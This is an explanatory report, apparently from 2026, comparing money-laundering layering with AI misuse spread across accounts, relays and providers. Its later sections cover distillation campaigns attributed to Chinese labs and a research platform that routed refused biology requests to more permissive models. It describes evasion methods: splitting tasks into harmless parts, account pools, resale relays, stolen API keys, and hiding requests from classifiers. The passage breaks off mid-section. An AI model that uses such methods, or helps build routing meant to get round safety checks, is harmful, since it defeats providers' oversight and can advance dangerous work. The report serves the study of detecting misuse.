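# Misuse of AI spread across many accounts and providers to evade detection

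## How money is layered and how AI services are reached

People who misuse AI models can spread the work over many accounts, intermediaries and companies, so that no single company sees all of it. Providers are the companies that run the models and give access to them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor traffic for abuse. Both safeguards work less well when no single request looks harmful, which is often the case. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) discusses fraudsters who used AI models to get remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also ask for. Task splitting, which research papers usually call decomposition, means dividing a task that a model would refuse into parts that each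 look harmless.

Launderers similarly pass money through accounts and companies in other people's names until no banker who handles part of it can tell where it came from. The US Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, its main law on the records banks must keep, in 1970, so there are now decades of evidence on what such rules achieve. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on how similar the two problems are.

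### The three stages of laundering

Money laundering makes criminal proceeds seem to come from legal activity. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates the amount laundered each year at 2 to 5% of the world's economic output, or $800 billion to $2 trillion, but adds that secrecy makes the total hard to estimate.

US bank examiners work from the *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Examination Manual* of the FFIEC, the council in which US banking regulators agree on common standards. The manual divides money laundering into three stages. In placement, criminals bring the money into the financial system without attracting attention, and they are most exposed at this stage. In layering, they move the money around, often through numerous accounts at several institutions, to make it harder to trace. In integration, they give the money a plausible legal source, for instance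 by buying and reselling property.

Suppose a drug dealer has $72,000 in cash in a country where banks must report cash deposits above $10,000. Eight acquaintances each deposit $9,000 of it in their own accounts at various banks. Each then pays a bill for "consulting" from a company that has no staff and no clients. That company sends the money to a second company abroad, which buys a flat and later sells it. The dealer controls both companies and draws the proceeds as income from property.

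Each acquaintance's bank saw a deposit below the threshold and a payment for services. The first company's bank saw eight payments, each from an apparently unrelated person, and the foreign bank saw one company paying another. None of the banks saw that the money came from drugs. In practice, placement and layering can also happen in one step. UNODC illustrates this with a similar case, in which "money mules" (people who let others use their accounts) pay a company of this kind. Some schemes skip a stage or repeat it several times.

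The eight deposits of $9,000 are an example of structuring, which means breaking a sum into smaller transactions to stay under a reporting threshold. Structuring has been a crime in the US since 1986.

### Owners and the names on the papers

The dealer's name appears on none of the early paperwork, and much of financial regulation is meant to uncover it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) defines the beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. A company may have more than one beneficial owner, and each must be a human being, even if the company's legal owner is another company.

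FATF and the Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) defines a shell company as one with no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business activities or employees. (The Egmont Group is an association of national financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions.) A front company does trade, and its owner hides illicit money among its ordinary income. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientist Jason Sharman cites a 2011 review of 213 cases of large-scale corruption, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts, with $56.4 billion passing through them.

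A nominee is a person or, sometimes, a company listed as owner or director but acting on someone else's instructions. Most countries allow this, and it has ordinary uses, such as having a director represent a group of shareholders on a board. FATF also describes "signature for sale" arrangements, in which the nominee knows nothing about the company. Some of these nominees sign undated resignation letters in advance so that the real owner can dismiss them at any time, even retroactively. Informal nominees, such as a spouse, friend or employee, are harder to find because nothing is in writing.

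Rules on company ownership usually set a threshold, and people can stay under it. FATF lets countries treat anyone who holds a certain share of a company as a beneficial owner, and that share may not exceed 25%. Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022), a campaign group's reply to a FATF consultation, gives an example in which one man indirectly holds half of a company through five nominees with 10% each. None of the five reaches the threshold. The man still meets FATF's definition, which counts indirect holdings and control by other means, such as special voting rights or the power to appoint the management. But an official who sees five small shareholders has no reason to add their holdings together.

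FATF and Egmont Group analysts reviewed 106 cases of concealed ownership. A large majority involved nominees, and in most cases a professional such as a lawyer, an accountant or a company-formation agent had also helped. The analysts judged about half of these professionals to be complicit and the rest to be negligent or unaware of the scheme. Only four had noticed something suspicious and reported it. All of these schemes were detected, so the figures may not hold for undetected ones.

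### How a request reaches a model

The simplest way to use an AI model is through an account with its provider. A person types into the provider's app, or a company's software sends requests through an API, a connection for programs. The provider can see the account, the payment details, the network address the request came from, and the text of the request and answer.

Many businesses go through a cloud platform instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also offer other companies' models. Which company handles the data depends on the product, and a customer could sometimes easily overlook the difference. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes requests sent to its Claude models through Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS. Amazon processes those sent through Amazon Bedrock, which is also an AWS service. Google Cloud offers both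 arrangements.

On Bedrock, the model's developer does not receive the text. *Data retention*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, sets out the rules for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days and shares none of the content with Anthropic. AWS staff may review the content because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. Someone who uses the same Claude model first through Anthropic and then through Bedrock therefore leaves the text of the two conversations with two different companies.

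A routing service, such as OpenRouter, is a lawful intermediary that gives customers access to many providers' models through one connection. The service can see everything a customer sends through it to any model. Each provider sees only the requests sent to its own models, and these arrive under the routing service's account unless the service passes on something that identifies the customer.

Relays also forward other people's requests through their own accounts, often against the provider's terms. Chinese users call them "transfer stations". The identity-software company Okta examined several in 2026. The operators of one explained on their website that they add accounts to a pool and send each customer's request through one of them. A configuration mistake showed that the service had 881 users. The provider sees an account holder who is not the person making the request, much as a company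 registrar sees a nominee rather than the owner. The provider also doesn't have the user's network address unless the relay passes it on. The relay's operator can read every request in full and may sell what customers have written.

### What zero data retention removes

Banks, hospitals and other organisations with strict duties of confidentiality often want an AI provider to keep none of their data. Under Anthropic's definition of zero data retention, the company does not store a customer's requests or the model's answers after the answer is returned. Automated classifiers still screen requests for dangerous content as they pass through, and Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results. If the system flags a conversation, the company may keep the text for up to two years.

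The provider loses the ability to review past requests. A customer's twelfth request may change how the provider would interpret the first eleven, but by then it no longer has their text unless one of them had already been flagged, and requests that look harmless mostly will not have been.

Anthropic tightened its rules for this reason in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models whose requests and answers must be stored for at least 30 days on every platform, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Businesses in regulated industries found this hard to accept, and at the start of September the company offered a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the stored data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems analyse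 a rolling window of traffic, and warnings go to the customer's own staff. Eligible customers could have zero data retention on the newest models until the system was ready, and by December Anthropic listed the system among the arrangements it offers.

OpenAI had announced its own system in August. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes it as safety monitoring that does not require OpenAI to retain customers' text. It too lets customers store the data on their own infrastructure, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

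Customer-held storage seems well suited to a bank whose employee misuses the service or whose password is stolen. It is less clear how well it works when the customer itself is misusing the service, since the warnings may go to the people they are about. Anthropic limits that risk by choosing which organisations are eligible. When it announced the system, Anthropic did not explain whether it can match the traffic of two customers who each hold their own logs.

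### Three kinds of spreading

Suppose that a harmful project needs twelve answers, and that each of the twelve questions looks innocent.

One person might open twelve accounts with the same provider and ask one question from each. Accounts that look unrelated but have one operator are called an account pool. The provider receives all twelve questions, but under twelve names, so it has the difficult task of establishing that the accounts belong to the same person or organisation, which is called account linking.

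Many people might instead share one account, as customers of a relay do. The twelve questions are then mixed with those of several hundred strangers in a single history. An analyst who assumes that one person wrote the whole history will find alarming combinations that arose by chance, and can easily miss the planned one. Closing the account cuts off every customer of the relay, whatever they were doing, until the operator moves them to another account.

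Finally, the person might split the project across three providers, sending four questions to each. Even if each provider linked its own accounts perfectly, it would see only a third of the project.

Real operations mix these patterns. In the relay with 881 users, one operator ran many accounts and many people shared each account. The distinction still matters because a measure that works against one pattern can have no effect on another. A provider that enforced a limit of one account per person would end account pools, but the same person could still use the same genuine passport to open accounts with three providers.

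### Money and AI answers compared

Money laundering and AI misuse are most alike in how they split activity into smaller parts. Eight deposits of $9,000, five shareholdings of 10% and twelve innocent questions all keep each part below the level that would prompt a closer look. The two differ in at least three ways, each of which needs to be checked against the documented cases.

Money has to come back together somewhere before its owner can spend it freely. UNODC describes laundering as usually circular because the money tends to return to the person who generated it. In the dealer's scheme, the eight parts come back together at the first company's bank, where an alert employee has a chance to notice. AI answers can be combined on a private computer, where no provider is present. In the attack that Brown and colleagues model, the attacker puts harmless-looking questions to a strong model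 with safeguards, then has a weaker model without safeguards, which the attacker controls, combine the answers. Terrorist financing may be a closer parallel. UNODC calls it linear because the money goes out to pay for something and does not return. But a finished plan usually has to be used outside the private computer at some point. The fraudster still has to attend the job interview, where an employer may notice what no provider could. It therefore helps to identify where the parts of each operation first came together and who was in a position to see it.

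Bank transfers and AI requests also leave different trails. A bank transfer leaves one record at the sender's bank and another at the receiver's, so investigators who get nothing from a careless or corrupt bank can try the other. US law requires banks to keep these records and, since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, to answer regulators' requests for information within 120 hours. The text of a request to an AI model is normally held by only one company, either the provider or a cloud platform, which may keep it for 30 days or not at all. An intermediary may hold a second copy, but the operator of a relay has little reason to show it to anyone. In each case, it therefore matters whose records revealed the operation and whether one company's records were enough.

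Deposits are also easier to measure than answers. Once a bank knows that eight deposits belong to one person, it can add them up and see that the total of $72,000 exceeds $10,000. Answers have no such total. A student, a novelist and a criminal might all ask the same twelve questions, so a person or a program has to judge what the set amounts to. A lenient judge lets an attack through, while a strict one produces false blocks, which are refusals of legitimate requests. The importance of each answer also varies, since one missing answer may make the other eleven useless or may make no difference. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is the exception because it requires very large numbers of answers, which a provider can count.

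### Three defences

Identity verification is the defence banks know best. In a know-your-customer check, a firm establishes who its customer is and, if the customer is a company, who its beneficial owner is. An AI provider can ask for such proof before it opens an account, or only before it unlocks a model's riskier capabilities. The second arrangement is called trusted access.

No single company can see the whole of an operation spread across several providers. Providers can help each other recognise their parts of it by sharing information about the abusive accounts and methods they find. Some banks go further and pool data on their customers' transactions.

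Aggregate detection means judging many requests together, across conversations or accounts. Brown and colleagues call such a monitor stateful. Theirs reads a store of a user's past requests and the answers to them, and blocks the user when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. It needs that history and a stable account or identifier to attach it to.

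## The copying campaigns against American AI models

AI companies routinely distil their own large models by training smaller, cheaper "student" models on the large models' answers. Anthropic calls it "illicit distillation" when a company covertly copies a competitor's model on an industrial scale without permission.

The reasoning trace, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering, is often the most useful material to copy, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. Anthropic therefore shows its customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and several of the labs it has accused were trying to recover the full text.

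A distiller needs hundreds of thousands or millions of answers, far more than one ordinary customer would ask for. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Chinese labs need other people's accounts, and thousands of them to collect that many answers.

### Seven months of accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, set out the case against three Chinese labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax). The labs generated over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within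 24 hours.

Two other American providers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Google's figure is much smaller than Anthropic's, but it refers to a single attack.

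In April the White House made the same accusation in a memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns, most of them run from China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that models built this way may not keep their abilities as providers get better at detecting distillation. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic alleged about 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

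On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

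The agencies also write that the companies divide their operations among several providers, platforms and routes "to avoid single-point detection". Some companies have systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one and check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies say DeepSeek used this material to train R1 and V3, but it released R1 in January 2025. The dates may be the only mistake, but these conflicts are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

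### The figures by company

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) appeared two days after the advisory. It describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
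| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | no figure |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

The periods differ, so the totals can't be used to rank the companies by intensity. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took place over two weeks, a daily average more than three times Moonshot's.

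Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. Alibaba wanted Claude's reasoning traces to train Qwen, and its staff also used Claude as a research assistant to develop their own models. The accounts belonged to two main pools, and when Anthropic banned one of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other.

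The total for Alibaba is more than five times the figure in Anthropic's June letter, although the two periods overlap by five weeks. Alibaba may have sped up its copying over the summer, or Anthropic may have later traced older traffic to it. The numbers of accounts are also hard to compare, because the letter gives a figure of about 25,000, while the September report gives only the size of one pool and the number of accounts active at the peak.

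According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Most of the 5,380 accounts it used appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

One of these customers was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. The engineer pasted in source code and working passwords from several Chinese firms, and Anthropic received all of this material. The engineer was a customer of Moonshot, which was a customer of a relay that controlled an Anthropic account under a false name, so finding the company behind an account does not always reveal who typed the request.

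DeepSeek did much the same, but only with selected customers who used its models through certain third-party programming tools. One such customer was an IT worker handling data from a Russian defence ministry agency. The worker's requests exposed working passwords for a government database.

The phone maker Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but it saved their conversations and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Many of those customers had come through routing services that Americans and Europeans commonly use. Most of the copying began near the end of a free trial of Xiaomi's model, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect material.

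Zhipu sent captured reasoning traces back through Claude to clean them up for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days in June. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu also tried to copy American models' skill at finding security flaws. Its employees first tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of its safeguards. They then collected answers from another American company's model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic observed that they chose these two models because they considered the safeguards weaker.

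SenseTime needed no accounts for part of its material, because it bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' traffic.

### What the accused companies and the critics say

The accused companies have said little. None of the three labs named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) writes in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that in September Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not reply to a question sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not answered a request from the state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

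Chinese officials have replied more forcefully. In July, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China opposes turning technology and trade into political issues, according to ifeng's *美方指控中国人工智能企业抄袭，外交部回应* (2026). The commerce ministry said the US agencies' accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry also accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry.

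In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 to make its new model, Kimi K3. The most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who wrote on X that only 15 days separated Fable 5's public release from K3's launch, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in record time. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post and several AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

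Fifteen days is too short to build such a model from another model's answers, though a lab could add some new material at the end of training. The three US agencies nevertheless repeated in September that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic's report does not support this claim. Most of the Moonshot requests it describes went to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and it attributes the attempt to copy Fable to Zhipu.

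Other critics argue that distillation is ordinary competition. Experts quoted by Shen pointed out that no one holds copyright in a model's output. Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" it had climbed itself. SenseTime was among those accused three months later. In February, Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The question was awkward for Anthropic because it had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books.

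Anthropic also has money at stake. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat research, told Bloomberg that the company distils its own models too, but that unauthorised distillation lets competitors develop models faster and perhaps undercut its prices. In July, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, defended distillation as a way of learning but said that companies should answer for breaches of privacy or contract. 林 reports both remarks.

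Most of these arguments concern whether the copying was wrong and how much it helped. A study of how misuse is spread across accounts depends more on whether the accounts were false and who controlled them, and almost all the figures on those questions come from Anthropic. Anthropic can easily count exchanges from its logs, but attributing them to a particular lab takes judgement, and it has described the kinds of evidence it used without publishing the evidence. The US agencies identify five of the seven labs that Anthropic named, which gives its attributions some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the providers.

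### The relay market

The labs mostly bought access from relays that already had many accounts and many other customers, rather than assembling the accounts themselves. In one case Anthropic described in February, a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that Anthropic and the White House misread this market as something a few labs designed to copy American models. Drawing partly on informal conversations with participants, she describes a much larger trade that runs openly on shopping sites and messaging services. University teachers, students, programmers and hobbyists use it because they want American models and cannot easily buy them. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian suggests that much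 of this use comes from China.

The trade has several layers, and Qian found that almost nobody runs all of them. At the top, merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide phone numbers, payment cards and technical advice on the providers' checks. The relay's operator combines these into a service, replaces accounts as providers close them, and takes payment in Chinese currency. Some customers use the service themselves, while others build it into their own products or resell it in smaller portions. If a provider shuts down one relay, the suppliers and customers remain, and someone can set up another within hours.

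The relays charge far less than the official price. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, written by a Chinese user, describes dozens of shops on Taobao, a large shopping site, selling access at a fifth to a tenth of that price. Okta separately found discounts of 70 to 90%. The relays can charge so little partly because their operators pay little for access. They collect the free credits that providers and cloud platforms give new customers, divide flat-rate subscriptions among several people, or use stolen cards. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that most relays run on two free software packages with legitimate uses, so an operator does not need to write the central program.

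Some operators also cheat their customers. Qian cites researchers at CISPA, a German computer security institute, who tested 17 relays and found that many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. On a medical test, what the relays sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while the real model scored 84%.

The third source of income is selling customers' conversations. A programmer's session with Claude contains real problems, Claude's attempts to solve them and often the programmer's confirmation that a solution worked, which makes it good training material. Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access is mainly a way to attract customers and that the profit comes from selling the logs, but she could not verify this. Anthropic's later account of SenseTime's purchases is more specific, but Anthropic is an interested party and its account does not establish how common such sales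 are.

A relay benefits from serving competing labs. Idle accounts earn it nothing, and more customers make its traffic more varied, so one lab's requests stand out less. When Anthropic examined Alibaba's pools, it found that some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The three companies compete with one another, but they could share a supplier without knowing it.

Criminals have long bought similar services. A professional launderer moves money for several unrelated groups for a fee and need not take part in their crimes. A company-formation agent sets up companies for hundreds of clients, often at one address and with the same few nominee directors. Both sell the same means of concealment to many clients, as a relay operator does with accounts.

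Relays resemble company formation agents only up to a point. Forming companies is lawful in most countries, and many formation agents have a legal duty to check their clients. A relay breaks the provider's terms by reselling access, and Qian writes that Chinese regulations also forbid unregistered AI services, though the authorities rarely act against small ones. A formation agent may never see what a client's company does with its bank account, whereas a relay operator can read every request. The operator is therefore more able to notice misuse, but has almost no incentive to report it.

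Price is a more troubling difference. Launderers charge for their services, so people with honest money have little reason to hire them. Relays charge much less than the provider does, so they attract many people who are hiding only their location. Customers who are hiding misuse blend in with these people and pay the same low price.

### MiniMax's shell company

According to Anthropic, MiniMax built its own relay through a shell company that has no obvious link to MiniMax and does not disclose its parent. The relay offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations between users and American models for training.

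If this is right, MiniMax reversed the usual arrangement, in which a lab hires a relay, writes its own questions and pays for the answers. A lab that owns a relay receives questions from real users, who pay to ask them. Because these users are ordinary customers, their requests are as varied as those of any other group of customers.

The business would be closer to a front company than to a shell company in FATF's terms, because it trades with the public. An investigator who examined the accounts of an empty company would find it suspicious, but this one has customers and income and could pass for another small reseller.

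Anthropic has published neither the company's name nor the evidence that connects it to MiniMax, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Anthropic's argument about motive is suggestive, but an ordinary relay might also sell only American models, because Chinese customers can buy Chinese ones directly and cheaply. The company's hidden ownership is stronger evidence. An owner who wanted only to make money from reselling would also have reasons to hide, since the business breaks Anthropic's terms, but MiniMax had more to lose from exposure than a small trader would.

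A provider that found the relay without knowing the beneficial owner would have seen a reseller breaking its terms. Knowing the owner would have revealed that a competitor was collecting the output of the provider's model.

### How Anthropic found the networks

In February Anthropic gave an example of a request that looks harmless by itself, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Variations of such a request exposed the campaigns because they arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all directed at the same narrow skill. Unconnected people would not have sent so many similar requests.

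DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic compared network addresses and other technical traces to establish which accounts belonged together.

Anthropic linked groups of accounts to particular labs mainly through metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's requests also fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic's own records seem to have been enough to discover most of the activity. For some campaigns, other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped to confirm who was responsible.

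Request volume per account would have been a poor way to detect some of these campaigns. Moonshot forwarded 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 a day. Many programmers send Claude more requests than that, so a limit strict enough to stop these accounts would have stopped the programmers too. Alibaba's accounts, at about 850 requests a day, were much easier to notice.

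Repetition is also becoming less useful as a signal, because a lab that forwards or replays its own customers' requests is sending questions that real people wrote for their own reasons. Providers then have to rely more on technical connections between accounts, and perhaps on attempts to extract reasoning traces, which Anthropic has trained automated classifiers to recognise.

Anthropic now tries to attribute an entire network of accounts to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning accounts one at a time. If an analyst closes one account in a pool of thousands, the operator loses almost nothing and learns which behaviour attracted attention. If the analyst first finds the accounts that share its infrastructure, the company can close them together and look for traces of the same organisation elsewhere. The analyst usually has no truthful documents from the account holder to start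 from. Anthropic may also require an identity check for accounts that show signs of resale.

It is hard to tell how well this works. Alibaba had another pool ready when it lost nearly 5,000 accounts. The totals Anthropic reports also rose sharply between February and September, although better detection could explain some of the increase. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, written shortly after the June accusation, is pessimistic.

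Providers can also make answers less useful to copiers. Anthropic does this for every customer by summarizing Claude's reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A researcher whom the provider wrongly suspects may then rely on a slightly degraded answer without knowing it, while a customer who is wrongly blocked knows about the block.

The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing activity across providers, cloud platforms and routing services. Comparison matters because the relays do not all send requests to the same services. The networks that Anthropic described in February ran partly through cloud platforms, and the relay with 881 users that Okta examined advertised its use of free credits for Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic does not receive the text of requests on Bedrock,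 so it could not have recognised a repeated prompt there.

### When a few dozen requests are enough

Many harmful projects require far fewer queries to a model than a training run does. A person with thirty questions creates no noticeable volume and has no reason to ask the same thing twice. If those questions had passed through Moonshot's network during those ten days, they would have made up one request in ten thousand, and each could have come from a different account. Qian makes a similar point about Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across many conversations. Clio once exposed a network of accounts producing spam, but spam is repetitive. She expects a harmful inquiry divided among several accounts to be much harder to detect.

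The labs also had little to lose from being caught, so they could keep going at a scale that made detection likely. If a provider blocks a tenth of a distiller's requests, the answers to the rest are still good training data, and the lab keeps the answers it has already stored even if it is banned. Someone planning a serious crime has more to fear from exposure and would probably be more careful, so the detected campaigns may make providers look better at finding misuse than they are.

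Measures that make answers less useful for training would not help much either. Hiding the reasoning trace hinders a lab that wants to copy how Claude thinks, but it makes little difference to a person who wants the result.

Shared infrastructure remains useful for detection, because even a small user's traffic carries the traces of the large relay it passes through. Anthropic's September report describes a new account, created with a randomly generated email address, that was relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to network addresses it had already connected with a banned group of accounts.

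One of the customers had used the relay to draft a complete grant application, in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm, but it reported the case because the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system.

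Anthropic could tell from the connection to the banned accounts that it was dealing with a relay, but not which of the tens of thousands of messages mattered. By the time anyone could read the application, the customer already had it. To stop such a project in time, a provider would have to recognise it from a handful of requests as they came in. The customer could also send some of those requests to another provider, as Zhipu's employees did when Fable's safeguards hindered them.

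## Operations that used several AI providers at once

Zhipu's employees switched models by hand when one company's safeguards got in their way. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a research platform whose operator had automated this switching. The platform served life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not sell Claude, and it used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

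An operator might divide a project among several AI providers so that none of them can understand it. But lawful businesses also buy from several providers, because one is cheaper or better at a particular task, so using a second provider isn't in itself a sign of concealment.

### A platform with a second model in reserve

The investigation began when someone asked Claude for help with a grant application and Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked the request. The research would have altered a virus, which can help scientists develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic's staff investigated further because the combination of the subject and the institute worried them.

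They found that such a request would normally have gone through a platform used by dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, at civilian and military institutions. The platform disguised its users' locations and sent their requests through a service with zero data retention. Anthropic has not named the scientists, their institutions or their countries. It does not claim that they intended harm, and it warns that identifying them could expose them to harm.

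The platform's developers were less careful with their own work. They used Claude to help build the platform, through resellers and false accounts outside the zero-data-retention service, where Anthropic could apparently read what they wrote. They described the academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked, and had built the fallback to the competitor's model to keep them satisfied.

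The fallback sent the scientists' sensitive requests to the competitor without much of the surrounding work, while Anthropic received the requests that its safeguards allowed. Neither company would have seen all of a scientist's project, and the zero-data-retention service kept no records from which to reconstruct it.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind it, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partner companies that offered zero data retention.

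After its return, the platform avoided Claude's safeguards more thoroughly. It sent biology requests to more permissive models, and the developers tested new versions to make sure that requests Claude would reject never reached it. The developers told Claude the change was meant to reduce excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code. A blocked request had exposed the platform in May, so keeping sensitive requests away from Claude's classifiers could make it harder to find.

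The scientists wanted a model they could not buy, and the developers wanted to keep them from running into refusals. The plan included getting around a safeguard, but Anthropic presents no evidence that anyone divided the work to keep each provider from understanding it. Dividing the work could easily have that effect anyway, because the company most likely to recognise a problem received the most innocent part.

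Anthropic reviewed 30 days of Claude activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

### A dozen customers in one account

The relay served more than a dozen customers, one of whom drafted a grant application for virus research. Anthropic received the whole application but could not tell which other messages from the relay's account came from the same person.

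The mixing probably did not help the application get past Anthropic's classifiers, which would presumably have allowed the same text from an honest customer's account. The customer drafted the whole application in one run, from the central hypothesis to the contingency plans, without splitting the task.

The application described a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities, but Anthropic could not verify from the account who was asking. Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such research and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological help only through trusted access.

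The relay's customers probably wanted access, since the relay also hid their locations. Anthropic does not report that any of them split a project among providers, but it could not have seen what they sent to other companies.

Criminals who steal access create a similar mixture. A company's software identifies itself to an AI provider with a secret code called an API key, and anyone who copies the key can send requests at the company's expense. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, broke into an AI vendor's testing system and took the vendor's keys for several providers.

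An identity check would not have helped any of those providers, because the vendor was a real company with a genuine account. The vendor's accountants might have noticed the theft first, because they see the bills.

### A dating network with a model for each job

An app studio in China, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001, gave each provider a separate job. It ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans and advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' side of these conversations, about 2.36 million messages, or more than 90 per user if the number of users was close to 25,000.

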